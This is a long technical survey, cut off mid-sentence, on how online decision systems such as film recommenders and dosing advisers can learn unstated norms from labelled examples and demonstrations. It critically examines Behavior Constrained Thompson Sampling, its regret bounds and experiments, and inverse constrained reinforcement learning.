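# Learning unstated norms from demonstrations in online decision systems

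## What an unstated norm is and how an online system can learn one

Online decision systems make a choice for someone, observe the response, and use it to improve the next choice. Film recommenders, advertising systems and some treatment advisers work this way. The response is recorded as a number called the reward, which the system learns to maximise. The people it serves also follow norms, or rules about acceptable behaviour, but often nobody has told the system what they are. One line of research tries to teach the system these norms from examples. Designers collect choices that people consider acceptable, infer a formal constraint from them, and enforce it while the system continues to learn from reward.

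A parent sets up a film account for a child, marks some titles as allowed and others as forbidden, and then leaves. The recommender then has to learn what the child enjoys and decide which of the thousands of titles the parent never looked at are allowed. Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) use this as their main example in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*. They also give a medical example, in which a doctor does not want a support system to recommend a drug that typically works, because it would harm the patient's quality of life.

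### Why reward does not supply the norm

If a twelve-year-old gives a horror film five stars, the recommender receives the same reward as it would for an equally enjoyable film that no parent would object to, and further ratings from the child only strengthen the case for recommending horror. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore treat the constraint as independent of the reward. It is imposed from outside and may forbid the choice with the highest reward.

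Correcting the reward by subtracting a penalty whenever the parent disapproves would require someone to watch every recommendation and report on it, and parents and doctors are rarely available for that. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore formalised a setting with two phases and designed an algorithm for it called Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling. In the first phase, the system may ask a teacher a limited number of times whether a given choice is acceptable. In the second, it makes recommendations and receives reward but no further information about the norm.

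People often cannot state the rules they follow, so the simpler approach of asking the parent for them may not work. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) distinguishes explicit norms, which people can put into words as laws or proverbs, from implicit ones, which no single verbal standard captures. For example, members of a culture largely agree on when someone is standing too close in conversation, but they cannot state a consistent rule for it. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) make a similar point about experts, whose constraints are often part of their skill and hard for them to express.

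In *YouthCare*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 parent-child pairs, with children aged 8 to 15, before building a video filter. The parents could sometimes name what they wanted, but at other times they found this difficult and conveyed their preferences through videos they had saved or shared. The sample is small, and the researchers chose families who already worried about online video, so the interviews show that the difficulty occurs but give little evidence of how common it is. They also show why one household's rules will not suit another. All the parents wanted violence and pornography blocked, but beyond that one worried mostly about gore and another about entertainment content.

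General principles are not enough for a system to work out a group's unstated norms. According to *Reading the Room* (2026), which concerns language models, norms vary between groups and over time, and some are "silly rules" that people enforce vigorously even though they don't affect anyone's material well-being. Nobody can derive such a rule by considering harm. Enforcement is not very informative, because people tend to react to a breach with silence or avoidance, and online communities often remove posts without explaining why. The system therefore has to observe what the particular group accepts.

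### Learning from reward, one choice at a time

The simplest formal model of the recommender is the contextual bandit. At each step the learner sees a context, such as the child's age and the features of the films on offer, picks one option (called an arm, after the lever of a slot machine), and observes the reward of that option only. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives online advertising and clinical trials as applications. The model makes the simplifying assumption that the learner's choice affects its reward but not which context comes next.

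The learner never observes the rewards the other arms would have given, so it has to explore by trying options whose value is still uncertain. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) illustrate the problem with three arms in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*. The learner has tried arms 1 and 2 a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and arm 3 only five times, with two successes. Arm 3 could still be better than arm 1, but a greedy learner will hardly ever find out because it keeps picking arm 1, which has the best record.

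Thompson sampling handles this by drawing one plausible success rate for each arm from the learner's current beliefs, then choosing the arm with the highest draw. The beliefs about arm 1 are narrow, so its draws fall close to 0.6. The beliefs about arm 3 are wide, so its draw is sometimes higher than arm 1's. Here the method picks arm 1 about 82% of the time, arm 3 about 18%, and arm 2 practically never. These are also the probabilities that each arm is the best, given the data so far. As results come in, the beliefs narrow and the method automatically explores less.

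Suppose arm 3 in the film example is a kind of film that the parent would forbid. Because the recommender has little data on such films, it suggests them in almost one recommendation out of five. Thompson sampling does not distinguish an option that is merely untried from one that people have avoided for a good reason.

Researchers usually measure the performance of a bandit by its regret, the reward lost compared with a stated best policy. Over T steps,

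R(T) = Σₜ (reward of the best policy's choice at step t − reward of the learner's choice at step t).

Regret depends on which policy is chosen as the best one, the benchmark. A recommender that rightly withholds a horror film the child would have loved incurs regret if the benchmark ignores the norm, but none if the benchmark obeys it. Two studies can therefore report very different regret for the same behaviour, and low regret may mean only that the system gained reward by breaking the norm.

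### Sequences of choices, and constraints on them

Some decisions change what comes next. A dose of a drug alters the patient's condition, and the first episode of a series leads to the second. The standard model for such cases is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and probabilities for the next state. A policy maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

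A constrained MDP adds a cost c(s, a) and a limit ε. In the form given by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, and leaving out a term that rewards randomness in the policy, the problem is to

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε,

where E denotes the expected value. This is how a norm enters the mathematics: choices that the norm forbids carry a cost, and the limit determines how much of that cost the policy may run up.

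The limit also determines whether the constraint is hard or soft. A soft constraint holds on average. Suppose a forbidden film has a cost of 1 and any other film 0, with no discounting, and ε is 0.1 per evening. A recommender meets this limit if it shows one forbidden film every tenth evening. It also meets the limit if it shows none for 99 evenings and ten on the hundredth. Few parents would consider these equivalent. A hard constraint rules out both. If costs are never negative, setting ε to zero makes the constraint hard, because the average cost can be zero only if a violation has no chance of occurring. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) write the hard version directly, as a condition that must hold with probability 1 at every step.

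An online system works with a learned constraint, which is an estimate of the true norm and may differ from it. Even if the system enforces this estimate as a hard constraint, any guarantee about the estimate applies to the norm only where the two agree.

### Three uses of a demonstration

A demonstration is a recorded choice or sequence of choices by someone the designers assume follows the norm. Researchers have used demonstrations in three main ways, each requiring a different assumption about that person.

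The most direct way to learn a norm from demonstrations is to copy the behaviour. Behaviour cloning treats the recorded situations and actions as training data for an ordinary prediction problem. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, this assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally and that the correct action can be read directly from the data. A cloned policy does not represent why the demonstrator acted as they did. Liu and colleagues point out that small prediction errors can take it into situations the demonstrator never faced, where it makes further errors, and that it transfers poorly to environments that work differently. A recommender that cloned the parent would suggest the films the parent tends to pick and ignore the child's own taste.

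Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for the reward that the demonstrator seems to be pursuing. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts it with behavioural cloning, using routes through a city as an example. Cloning learns to turn right at a particular intersection, while IRL searches for the reward function that best explains the routes as a whole. IRL assumes that the demonstrator pursues some reward reasonably well. But many different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal, so the demonstrations alone do not determine which one the person was pursuing.

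Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) usually takes the reward as known and infers the constraint. If the demonstrator passed up an available option that would have earned more reward, a constraint may explain why. Zhang and colleagues apply this reasoning explicitly in simulated control tasks. They generate alternatives close to the demonstrated behaviour that would have earned more reward, and treat them as evidence of what the constraint forbids. This reasoning assumes that the demonstrator obeys the constraint and otherwise does about as well as possible. Many methods relax the second assumption somewhat by modelling a person who usually picks good permitted options and occasionally picks mediocre ones.

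Treating a constraint as a large penalty, as IRL would, can lead a system to break the constraint in a new environment. Liu and colleagues give an example, illustrated here with specific numbers. The shortest path to a goal runs through a certain state and earns 10, while a detour earns 9, and the demonstrator always takes the detour. This could be because the state is forbidden or because passing through it carries a penalty of 1.5, which lowers the short path's total to 8.5. In a new environment where the detour earns only 8, a system that learned the penalty takes the short path for 8.5, while one that learned the constraint still takes the detour.

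A system that treats the norm as a penalty will still recommend a forbidden film if it is popular enough. Whether that is a mistake depends on the norm. A parent who would make an exception for an outstanding war film has something like a penalty in mind, so a strict constraint would misrepresent their norm.

The assumption of a known reward should be questioned more often than it is. Suppose the system has only a record of films that the parent put on, and assumes the parent chose them to maximise the child's enjoyment. If the parent was actually choosing films they could stand to watch themselves, every popular cartoon they skipped will look forbidden. Mixing several demonstrators makes this worse, because differences in taste can be mistaken for differences in what is permitted. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) addresses both problems by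 sorting demonstrations into groups, estimating separate reward weights for each group, and inferring only the constraints that all groups share. Explicit labels avoid much of the difficulty, because when a parent marks a film as unsuitable, the system does not need to work out what the parent was trying to achieve. It needs only some confidence that the marks are consistent.

### From examples to a running system

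Inference is one stage of a longer process. Designers first collect examples, and what they leave out limits every later stage. If the parent never marked a documentary about war, for example, the marks may not show whether the parent objects to violence or only to violent entertainment. The designers then infer a constraint and decide how it combines with reward, such as whether it rules a film out or only counts against it. They also have to limit exploration, because uncertainty about either the constraint or the reward can lead the system to try films that nobody has vetted. Once the system is running, they monitor it for the effects of a wrong inference and audit it by comparing its decisions with fresh judgements from the parent. If an audit goes badly, they return to collecting examples.

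A learned constraint can be too strict, forbidding acceptable choices, or too lenient, permitting unacceptable ones. The families Zhao and colleagues interviewed had encountered both problems with existing filters. One teenager complained, "I can't find what I want to watch", and another sometimes came across gory content.

The same method can be both too cautious and too permissive. Papadopoulos and Vouros examine a common approach that estimates the probability that each step is safe and multiplies these estimates along the whole sequence. A hundred steps that each look 99% safe then score about 37%, so a system that judges whole sequences this way will avoid much harmless behaviour. But the approach also weights each sequence by the exponential of its reward. A single step with an even chance of being unsafe halves a sequence's weight, while one extra unit of reward multiplies it by about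 2.7. A sequence with enough extra reward therefore outweighs a safer one, even if it has only an even chance of being safe.

The system's data doesn't reliably reveal either error. A choice is a violation if the true norm forbids it, even if the learned constraint permits it. A recommender that is too lenient can therefore show forbidden films without recording any violations, while high ratings from the child make those films look like good choices. A recommender that is too strict never shows the films it has wrongly excluded, so it receives no ratings that could reveal the mistake.

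## Learning a norm from labelled examples and applying it in a contextual bandit

Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling collects examples, learns a norm from them, and enforces that norm while learning from reward. When Balakrishnan and colleagues introduced it in 2018, they knew of no earlier work that inferred a constraint and then used it to control an online learner. The algorithm is simple enough to check by hand, and doing the arithmetic reveals several of its weaknesses.

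### Teaching first, then choosing

The teacher answers N questions about options that the system picks, then gives no more answers. The system uses these answers to estimate each option's permissibility in a given context, a number that should be close to 1 if the norm allows the option and close to 0 if the norm forbids it. This estimate stays fixed during the T rounds of recommendation, while the system keeps updating its reward estimates.

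Both estimates use the same linear model. The context is a vector c of d features, such as a film's genres. Each option k has an unknown vector of reward weights and another of permissibility weights. The dot product of c with the first gives the expected reward, and its dot product with the second gives the permissibility. The system represents its uncertainty about each weight vector as a Gaussian distribution centred on the best estimate so far, with covariance v²Bₖ⁻¹, where v is a constant. The matrix Bₖ starts as the identity and gains the term ccᵀ each time the system tries option k in context c. The distributions for an option therefore narrow only when the system tries that option, and mainly for contexts similar to those in which it was tried.

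In each recommendation round, the system draws one plausible reward r̃ₖ and one plausible permissibility p̃ₖ for every option, and picks the option with the highest score

(1 − w) r̃ₖ + w p̃ₖ.

The designer sets the norm weight w. At w = 1 the system ignores reward, and at w = 0 it ignores the norm. (Balakrishnan and colleagues use a parameter σ, which equals 1 − w.)

The papers' sign convention for the teacher's answers is inconsistent. *Using Contextual Bandits with Behavioral Constraints for Constrained Online Movie Recommendation* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018), a short demonstration paper from July 2018, has the system maximise them. The longer paper describes them as feedback on whether a choice is allowed, but then has the system minimise them and sums them to count errors. The score makes sense only if higher values mean more acceptable choices, so this section uses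 1 for permitted and 0 for forbidden.

Thompson sampling normally updates its beliefs after a poor result, which makes the same mistake less likely. With a frozen norm estimate, the system keeps drawing permissibilities from beliefs that stopped changing when teaching ended. If the belief about a forbidden option is still wide at that point, some draws will make the option look acceptable, and the resulting violation will not correct the belief. In the same context, such a draw is as likely in round 50,000 as in round 1. The interface in the July 2018 demonstration partly remedies this by letting users add examples later and adjust w themselves.

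### How much weight the norm needs

Even if the system has estimated everything correctly, it can still recommend a forbidden film when w is too low. Suppose a permitted film has reward 0.4 and permissibility 0.9, and a forbidden one has reward 0.9 and permissibility 0.1. The permitted film scores 0.4(1 − w) + 0.9w, or 0.4 + 0.5w. The forbidden one scores 0.9(1 − w) + 0.1w, or 0.9 − 0.8w. The scores are equal at w = 0.5/1.3, about 0.385. The system always recommends the forbidden film when w is below that value and the permitted film when w is above it.

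More generally, let Δr be the extra reward that the forbidden option offers and Δp the extra permissibility of the permitted one. The system obeys only if

w > Δr / (Δr + Δp).

If permissibilities were exactly 1 and 0 and rewards stayed between 0 and 1, the right-hand side would be at most one half, so any w above 0.5 would guarantee that the system follows the norm. Learned permissibilities are rarely exactly 1 or 0. A smaller estimated gap between permitted and forbidden options requires a larger w, and the designer does not know the gap when choosing w.

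Despite the algorithm's name, the norm enters the score as a penalty. Dividing the score by 1 − w gives the reward plus λ times the permissibility, where λ = w/(1 − w), so an option loses λ for each unit of permissibility it lacks. At the threshold in the example, λ is 0.625.

In *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022) compared penalties with constraints in a driving simulation. They chose a penalty on bad driving that worked when the car had to keep a target speed, then changed the task. When the car had to pull over instead, the penalty was too strong and the car did not complete the task. When three vehicles blocked the road, the penalty was too weak and the car tried to drive between them. A controller that treated the same driving rules as a constraint handled both changes without tuning. Even when the researchers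 retuned the penalty for each scenario, the smallest value that kept the driving acceptable earned less reward than the constraint did. These results come from one simulator and a small set of scenarios, but the problem follows from the formula above, because the right weight depends on Δr, which changes with the task.

### What the regret theorems guarantee

Balakrishnan and colleagues prove two upper bounds on regret. Both build on an existing bound, B(T), for ordinary contextual Thompson sampling. Ignoring logarithmic factors, B(T) grows like T^((1+z)/2) for a constant z between 0 and 1. This is slower than T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

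The first theorem compares the system with a policy that maximises reward and ignores the norm. With high probability, the regret is at most

(1 − w) B(T) + w · C · T,

where C depends on the size of the contexts, the reward weights and the permissibility weights. The second term is linear in T. When norm and reward disagree, it has to be. In the film example with w = 0.5, the system correctly gives up 0.5 units of reward in every round for as long as it runs, and this benchmark counts all of it as regret.

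Balakrishnan and colleagues comment that the linear term disappears if the norm-following policy and the reward-maximising one are close. The comment is reasonable, but the theorem as stated doesn't imply it. Their proof uses the distance between the two weight vectors, which is zero when the vectors are equal, but the last step replaces that distance with the length of a sum of the largest weights, which doesn't vanish in that case. A more basic problem is that the proof subtracts the chosen option's blended score from the best available reward, when it should subtract the reward the option actually earns. At w = 1, a permitted film that nobody enjoys has a score of 1, so it would incur no regret.

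The second theorem changes the benchmark to a policy that already blends reward and permissibility, using their true values and an ideal weight w*. The bound becomes

max(1 − w*, 1 − w) B(T) + max(w*, w) B(N),

which is sublinear in both T and N. This sounds much better, but the improvement comes from the new benchmark, which no longer counts reward given up for the norm as a loss. The bound also cannot hold in general when w differs from w*. Take the two films again, with perfect estimates, w* = 0.5 and w = 0.3. The benchmark picks the permitted film, which its own blend values at 0.65. The system picks the forbidden one, which the same blend values at 0.5. The system therefore loses 0.15 in every round, and no amount of experience reduces the loss.

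The term B(N) has a different problem, which is that it adds up mistakes over only the N teaching rounds, while the frozen norm estimate affects all T rounds that follow. If that estimate causes a wrong choice in 1% of those rounds, the loss grows in proportion to T. A correct bound would need a term for T times the error that remains after teaching.

Both theorems bound a quantity in which reward can compensate for breaking the norm, so even with flawless proofs, neither would limit the number of violations. A parent who wants to know how many forbidden films to expect has only experimental evidence to rely on.

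### The film experiment

Balakrishnan and colleagues used MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and kept the 100 users who had rated the most films and the 1,000 films with the most ratings. They filled the gaps in the ratings with predictions based on similar users. Because the data contain no norms, the researchers constructed one. They gave each user a random age band, following US census proportions, and wrote a table of the genres each of the seven age bands may see. A film is forbidden to a user if any of its genres is forbidden to the user's age band.

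The set-up reverses the parent's problem. The films are the contexts and the users are the options, so the system sees a film and decides which of the 100 users to recommend it to. To avoid a violation, it needs to find only one user who may see the film, which is easier than judging every film for one child. Obeying the norm also lowers ratings little, because ages are random and so unrelated to users' ratings. If one user who would rate a film highly is too young for it, another is probably old enough.

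The researchers taught the system the norm on 200 films and tested it on others for 50,000 rounds. They repeated this five times with different teaching films. During teaching, the system chose its questions either at random or by Thompson sampling, which favours options that look permitted. Each cell below gives the average regret per round, measured against a benchmark that ignores the norm, followed by the number of violations. The last row is a baseline that is given the true rule and never breaks it.

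| Norm weight w | Thompson, N = 5,000 | Thompson, N = 100,000 | Random, N = 5,000 | Random, N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.310 / 787 | 0.284 / 489 | 0.293 / 177 | 0.277 / 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.279 / 572 | 0.220 / 542 | 0.275 / 258 | 0.222 / 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.240 / 878 | 0.206 / 734 | 0.241 / 646 | 0.193 / 212 |
| 0.25 | 0.204 / 4,834 | 0.201 / 2,413 | 0.201 / 3,045 | 0.181 / 2,417 |
| 0 | 0.176 / 22,007 | 0.171 / 22,900 | 0.179 / 24,155 | 0.181 / 27,654 |
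| True rule given | 0.214 / 0 | 0.207 / 0 | 0.215 / 0 | 0.229 / 0 |

Without the norm, the system violates it in about half of all rounds. Giving the norm a weight of 0.5 cuts this to between 0.4% and 1.8% and reduces reward modestly. At w = 0.25, the system still commits thousands of violations even after 100,000 random questions, which is consistent with the threshold formula. If the permissibilities are exactly 1 and 0, a system with that weight picks the forbidden choice whenever its reward is more than a third of a unit higher than the permitted choice's.

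Balakrishnan and colleagues highlight the result for w = 0.75 with 100,000 random questions, where they say the system made no errors and beat the baseline that knows the rule. Their own figures show an average of 4.6 violations, which is still very few. The system's advantage in regret, 0.222 against the baseline's 0.229, is too small to mean much. The baseline doesn't use the teaching examples, yet its regret varies between 0.207 and 0.229 across values of N, so differences of this size come from variation between runs.

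The number of questions is a more serious limitation. There are 20,000 possible pairs of a teaching film and a user, so 100,000 random questions cover each pair about five times. The experiment shows that the algorithm can learn a simple rule from abundant, perfectly consistent answers and apply it to new films, but not that a parent could answer enough questions to teach it. The July 2018 demonstration describes its teaching phase as a parent answering a few queries, but even the smallest N in the later experiment is 5,000.

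### Why random questions may teach more

With w = 1, violations after random teaching fell steadily as the number of questions, N, increased, from 177 to 32, 1, 0.2 and finally 0 at N = 100,000. With Thompson sampling, there were 787, 296, 322, 224 and 489 violations for the same values of N, with no clear trend after the first step. Balakrishnan and colleagues call the advantage of random teaching surprising and do not explain it.

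A plausible explanation, though nobody has tested it on this data, is that Thompson sampling optimizes for the wrong goal during teaching. It searches for permitted choices, and once it has found some for a given kind of film, it keeps querying them. It learns little about the other users, so its estimates for them stay uncertain. This would be harmless if learning continued, but the recommendation phase keeps sampling from those uncertain estimates without correcting them. Random queries spread the teacher's answers evenly, so few estimates stay uncertain.

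Lindner and colleagues provide some support from a related problem. They also use two phases, but the reward is known from the start and the task is to find the best permitted option with as few questions as possible. In a small synthetic test with ten options, asking about the most rewarding uncertain option took more questions than asking about the most informative one. The analogy is imperfect, since the method that took more questions pursued reward and Thompson teaching pursues permissibility, but both ask about options that look good when other answers would be more useful.

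Adaptive Constraint Learning, the algorithm that Lindner and colleagues propose, improves on random questions by keeping a list of options whose status could still affect the final choice. It drops an option once the answers show with high confidence that it is permitted or forbidden, or once a known permitted option offers more reward. It then asks the questions that most reduce uncertainty about the remaining options. In the film example, this would avoid asking a parent about films the child would not enjoy. Their analysis also shows that the number of questions needed rises with the inverse square of an option's distance from the boundary between permitted and forbidden, so halving the distance can quadruple the number of questions.

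A recommender cannot use this method directly, because it has no data yet on what the child likes when the parent sets up the account. The method also still needs many answers. In the driving simulation, the version with a guarantee needed about 100,000. Narrower confidence intervals, chosen by trial and error, reduced this to about 1,000 and still gave the correct result in the tests, but without the guarantee.

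### The warfarin experiment

The second experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues uses records of patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose is hard to predict. The context has 39 features, such as age and other medicines. The options are a low, medium or high dose, and choosing the correct one gives a reward. The researchers again constructed the constraint. They gave patients two artificial features at random, declared that the drug would seriously reduce the quality of life of anyone who had both, and added a "no dose" option for those patients.

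Here the norm conflicts with reward by design, because withholding the drug never earns anything. Over 20,000 rounds, a system that ignored the norm had an average regret of about 0.37 and about 5,100 violations. The baseline that knew the rule had a regret of about 0.53. These figures are consistent with about a quarter of the patients having both features. A system that doses correctly 63% of the time loses about 0.16 per round by withholding treatment from a quarter of its patients, which is the difference between the two regrets. Any algorithm that obeys this norm incurs the same fixed loss.

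Balakrishnan and colleagues report that, after 50,000 teaching questions, the system at w = 0.75 matched the baseline's regret with only about 75 errors per 1,000 decisions. In their detailed results, however, that error rate is for 5,000 questions, and the rate for 50,000 is about 135 per 1,000. The violations at this weight, out of 20,000 decisions, were as follows:

| Teaching questions N | Thompson sampling | Random |
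|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,488 | 211 |
| 10,000 | 765 | 180 |
| 50,000 | 2,705 | 183 |
| 75,000 | 4,752 | 164 |
| 100,000 | 4,714 | 170 |

A rate of 75 per 1,000 also understates how often the system failed the patients the norm was meant to protect. If only about 5,100 decisions concerned patients with both features, 1,488 violations means the system gave the drug to about 29% of them. With 100,000 Thompson questions, it gave the drug to about 92% of them, barely fewer than with no norm. With random teaching, the figure stayed at about 3% to 4%.

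When Thompson sampling chose the questions, more teaching made the system worse at w = 0.75 but not at w = 1. At w = 1, the system committed only 86 violations after 100,000 such questions, compared with 143 after random teaching. Only the ranking of the options matters at w = 1, but the size of the difference in permissibility between them also matters at w = 0.75. The system must therefore have ranked the options correctly for most protected patients while greatly underestimating that difference.

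How Thompson sampling chooses questions could explain this pattern, although this is again an inference. It soon stops proposing doses for patients with both features, so nearly all its later questions about doses concern patients who are allowed a dose. The linear model fits those cases, but it cannot represent a rule that applies only when two features occur together, so it overestimates how acceptable a dose is for patients with both. Each additional question about a patient who is allowed a dose raises that estimate further.

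Designers need to test the learned norm at the weight the system will use. In a test at w = 1, both ways of teaching would have worked well, and the one that failed at w = 0.75 would have done slightly better.

### What later work changes

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 address parts of this design. The closest in aim, *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026), replaces yes-or-no labels with reasons. If a person rejects a film and says they wanted one from the 1990s, that reason also rules out thousands of other films. The paper's algorithm, TRACE, tests the requirements that such remarks suggest before enforcing them. It generates several options that satisfy a suggested requirement and shows them to the user. If the feedback contradicts the requirement, TRACE drops it. If the requirement survives a fixed number of tests, TRACE adds it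 to the set it enforces and looks for the next one.

On a film recommendation task, TRACE produced an acceptable final film 73% of the time after at most 20 suggestions and 86% after at most 60. The best results from the prompting methods tested for comparison were 42% and 48%. These limits are much closer than 5,000 labels to what a parent might tolerate. The gain depends on feedback that names a missing requirement. With such feedback, the number of suggestions TRACE needs grows with the number of requirements the user has, divided by the probability that a useful remark reveals a missing one, rather than with the number of requirements TRACE has to consider.

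TRACE improves on the teaching phase only. It searches for one acceptable answer, receives feedback on every suggestion and never observes a numerical reward, so it does not have to keep learning a child's taste after the parent has left. It also assumes that the true requirements are among its candidates.

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) keeps reward and norm separate. Its method learns from two kinds of human judgement: comparisons showing which behaviour people prefer, and yes-or-no labels showing which behaviour is safe. The safety labels define the set of allowed policies, so the method does not simply trade them against preference with a fixed weight. But all the learning takes place before deployment. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) questions the separation, on the grounds that real preferences often mix several aims that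 nobody has labelled. For example, a parent may mark a film as unsuitable simply because they find it irritating, and Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling would enforce that mark as part of the norm.

Neither 2018 experiment used a norm that came from people. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) describes a dataset in which 101 participants judged 300 scenarios involving killing, deception or lawbreaking, choosing between blame, neutral and support. A model that grouped the scenarios by context matched the majority judgement about 60% of the time, against about 30% for a language model prompted directly. These figures are not comparable with the violation rates above, because this was a prediction task with no reward to pursue and the scenarios were deliberately ambiguous. But they suggest that human judgements are much harder to learn than a genre table that always gives the same answer.

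The easiest assumption to relax is that the teacher never returns. Some bandit algorithms observe a cost after every choice, but that requires constant supervision. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggested letting the system ask occasional questions during the recommendation phase. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar learner, which consults a mentor when a situation is unlike any it has met before. The mentor then shows what they would do. Under the paper's assumptions, the learner's average regret relative to the mentor and the share of rounds in which it asks for help both fall towards zero, even when some mistakes are irreversible.

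For a recommender, this would mean asking the parent about unfamiliar films, but less and less often. The guarantee may take a very long time to become useful, though. The regret bound grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, as in the film experiment, doubling the number of rounds lowers the bound on average regret by only about 3%. When no mentor is available, the learner can decline to act if its input looks unfamiliar. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies this approach for bandits. A film recommender can leave a slot empty with little harm, but giving no dose to a patient who needs a blood thinner can cause harm.

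## Inferring constraints from sequences of actions

Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling depends on a teacher who labels thousands of individual choices, and often no such labels exist. A hospital, for example, may have years of records showing which drugs its doctors prescribed and in what order, but not which treatments they ruled out. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is designed to infer unstated rules from such records by looking for rewarding options that people passed up.

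### The most likely constraint

This requires a model of people who pursue reward imperfectly. Most ICRL methods use one that Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted from earlier work on inferring rewards. The probability of a whole sequence of actions ξ is proportional to exp(R(ξ)), where R(ξ) is its total reward. If F is the set of forbidden choices, a sequence that contains any of them has probability zero, and every other sequence has probability

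P(ξ | F) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(F).

The normalising sum Z(F) adds up exp(R) over all the sequences that F permits, so that the probabilities total 1.

For N independent demonstrations, the likelihood is the product of N such terms. The numerators depend only on the demonstrations and the known reward, so F affects the likelihood in just two ways. The likelihood drops to zero if F rules out a demonstration, and otherwise it grows as Z(F) shrinks. Forbidding a sequence takes its exp(R) out of the sum, which means that

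Z(F) = Z(∅) × (1 − p(F)),

where Z(∅) is the sum with nothing forbidden and p(F) is the probability that an unconstrained person would choose a sequence that F rules out. If all constraints are equally plausible beforehand, the most likely one removes the most probable sequences that nobody demonstrated.

Suppose a driver can take route A, B or C, with rewards of −2, −3 and −4, and all five recorded trips use C. An unconstrained driver would take A on 67% of trips, B on 24% and C on 9%.

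| Forbidden routes | Z(F) | Probability of C | Likelihood of five trips by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.203 | 0.09 | 0.000006 |
| B | 0.154 | 0.12 | 0.00002 |
| A | 0.068 | 0.27 | 0.0014 |
| A and B | 0.018 | 1 | 1 |

The trips are most likely if both A and B are forbidden, which is a reasonable conclusion here. But maximizing likelihood also forbids routes about which the trips provide almost no evidence. Suppose there is also a route D with a reward of −8, which an unconstrained driver would take about once in 600 trips. With A and B forbidden and D open, the likelihood is 0.91, and forbidding D as well raises it to 1. Scobee and Sastry point out that if any combination of states and actions can serve as a constraint, the most likely one always forbids everything that is not in the demonstrations. A recommender built this way could show a child only the films that the parent had already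 played.

### Adding one prohibition at a time

To avoid this result, Scobee and Sastry consider only simple candidates, each of which forbids a single state, action or feature. Their algorithm starts with no constraint. For each candidate, it calculates the share of sequences under the current model that would include it at least once. It discards any candidate that appears in a demonstration, adds the remaining one with the largest share as a constraint, and recalculates the shares before adding the next. This greedy search may miss the best set of constraints, but it always removes at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

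The search stops when another prohibition would barely improve the fit. Scobee and Sastry measure the fit by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the demonstrated sequences and the model's predictions, which is zero when the two match. They keep a prohibition only if it lowers the divergence by more than a threshold, which they set at 0.1. In the route example, forbidding A lowers the divergence by 1.1, and then forbidding B lowers it by another 1.3. Forbidding D would lower it by only 0.02, so the algorithm stops and leaves D open.

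Scobee and Sastry chose this measure because it does not depend on the number of demonstrations, but they do not discuss the drawback of this. A single trip by C gives the same divergence as five, so the algorithm would forbid A and B after one trip, even though a driver who was free to use B would still take C 27% of the time. A penalty on the size of the constraint, which they mention but do not use, can account for the amount of evidence. Suppose each forbidden route must raise the total log-likelihood by at least 2. After one trip, forbidding A and B gains 2.4, short of the required 4, so both stay open. After five trips the gain is 12, which is enough to forbid both.

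In a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, every constraint the algorithm found was true. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal lay to the right and the demonstrators would not have made that move anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model matched the demonstrations closely, but many of its constraints were false.

Scobee and Sastry also tested the algorithm on people. They divided a floor into one-foot squares and had sixteen volunteers walk around an obstacle to a fixed goal. The algorithm detected the obstacle in the middle but also wrongly marked three other squares as forbidden. It left some of the obstacle's squares unmarked because the squares it had already marked made people unlikely to reach them. A lower threshold would have included these squares but risked adding more false ones.

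The volunteers had also walked across the same space without the obstacle, and the researchers used those walks to estimate the reward. Online systems seldom have such a baseline. For example, a parent's choices on evenings without the child reflect the parent's own taste, which is a different reward from the child's enjoyment.

The result also depends on the assumption about how reliably people choose the better option. If the three routes had rewards of −0.2, −0.3 and −0.4, an unconstrained driver would take route C 30% of the time, and five trips on C would be much weaker evidence of a constraint. Mistakes by the demonstrator matter even more, because a single recorded trip on route A would prevent the algorithm from ever forbidding A, however many other trips avoided it.

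### The loop with neural networks

The greedy algorithm has to enumerate the possible states and know how actions change them. This is impossible for a robot with continuous joint angles or a patient described by dozens of measurements. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) removed both requirements by training a neural network ζ(s, a) to estimate whether action a is permitted in state s. The network outputs a score between 0 and 1, and the score for a sequence is the product of the scores of its steps.

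The method alternates between a policy and a constraint. It first trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected cost, 1 − ζ, below a very small limit. It then compares the sequences that this policy produces with the demonstrations and changes the network in the direction

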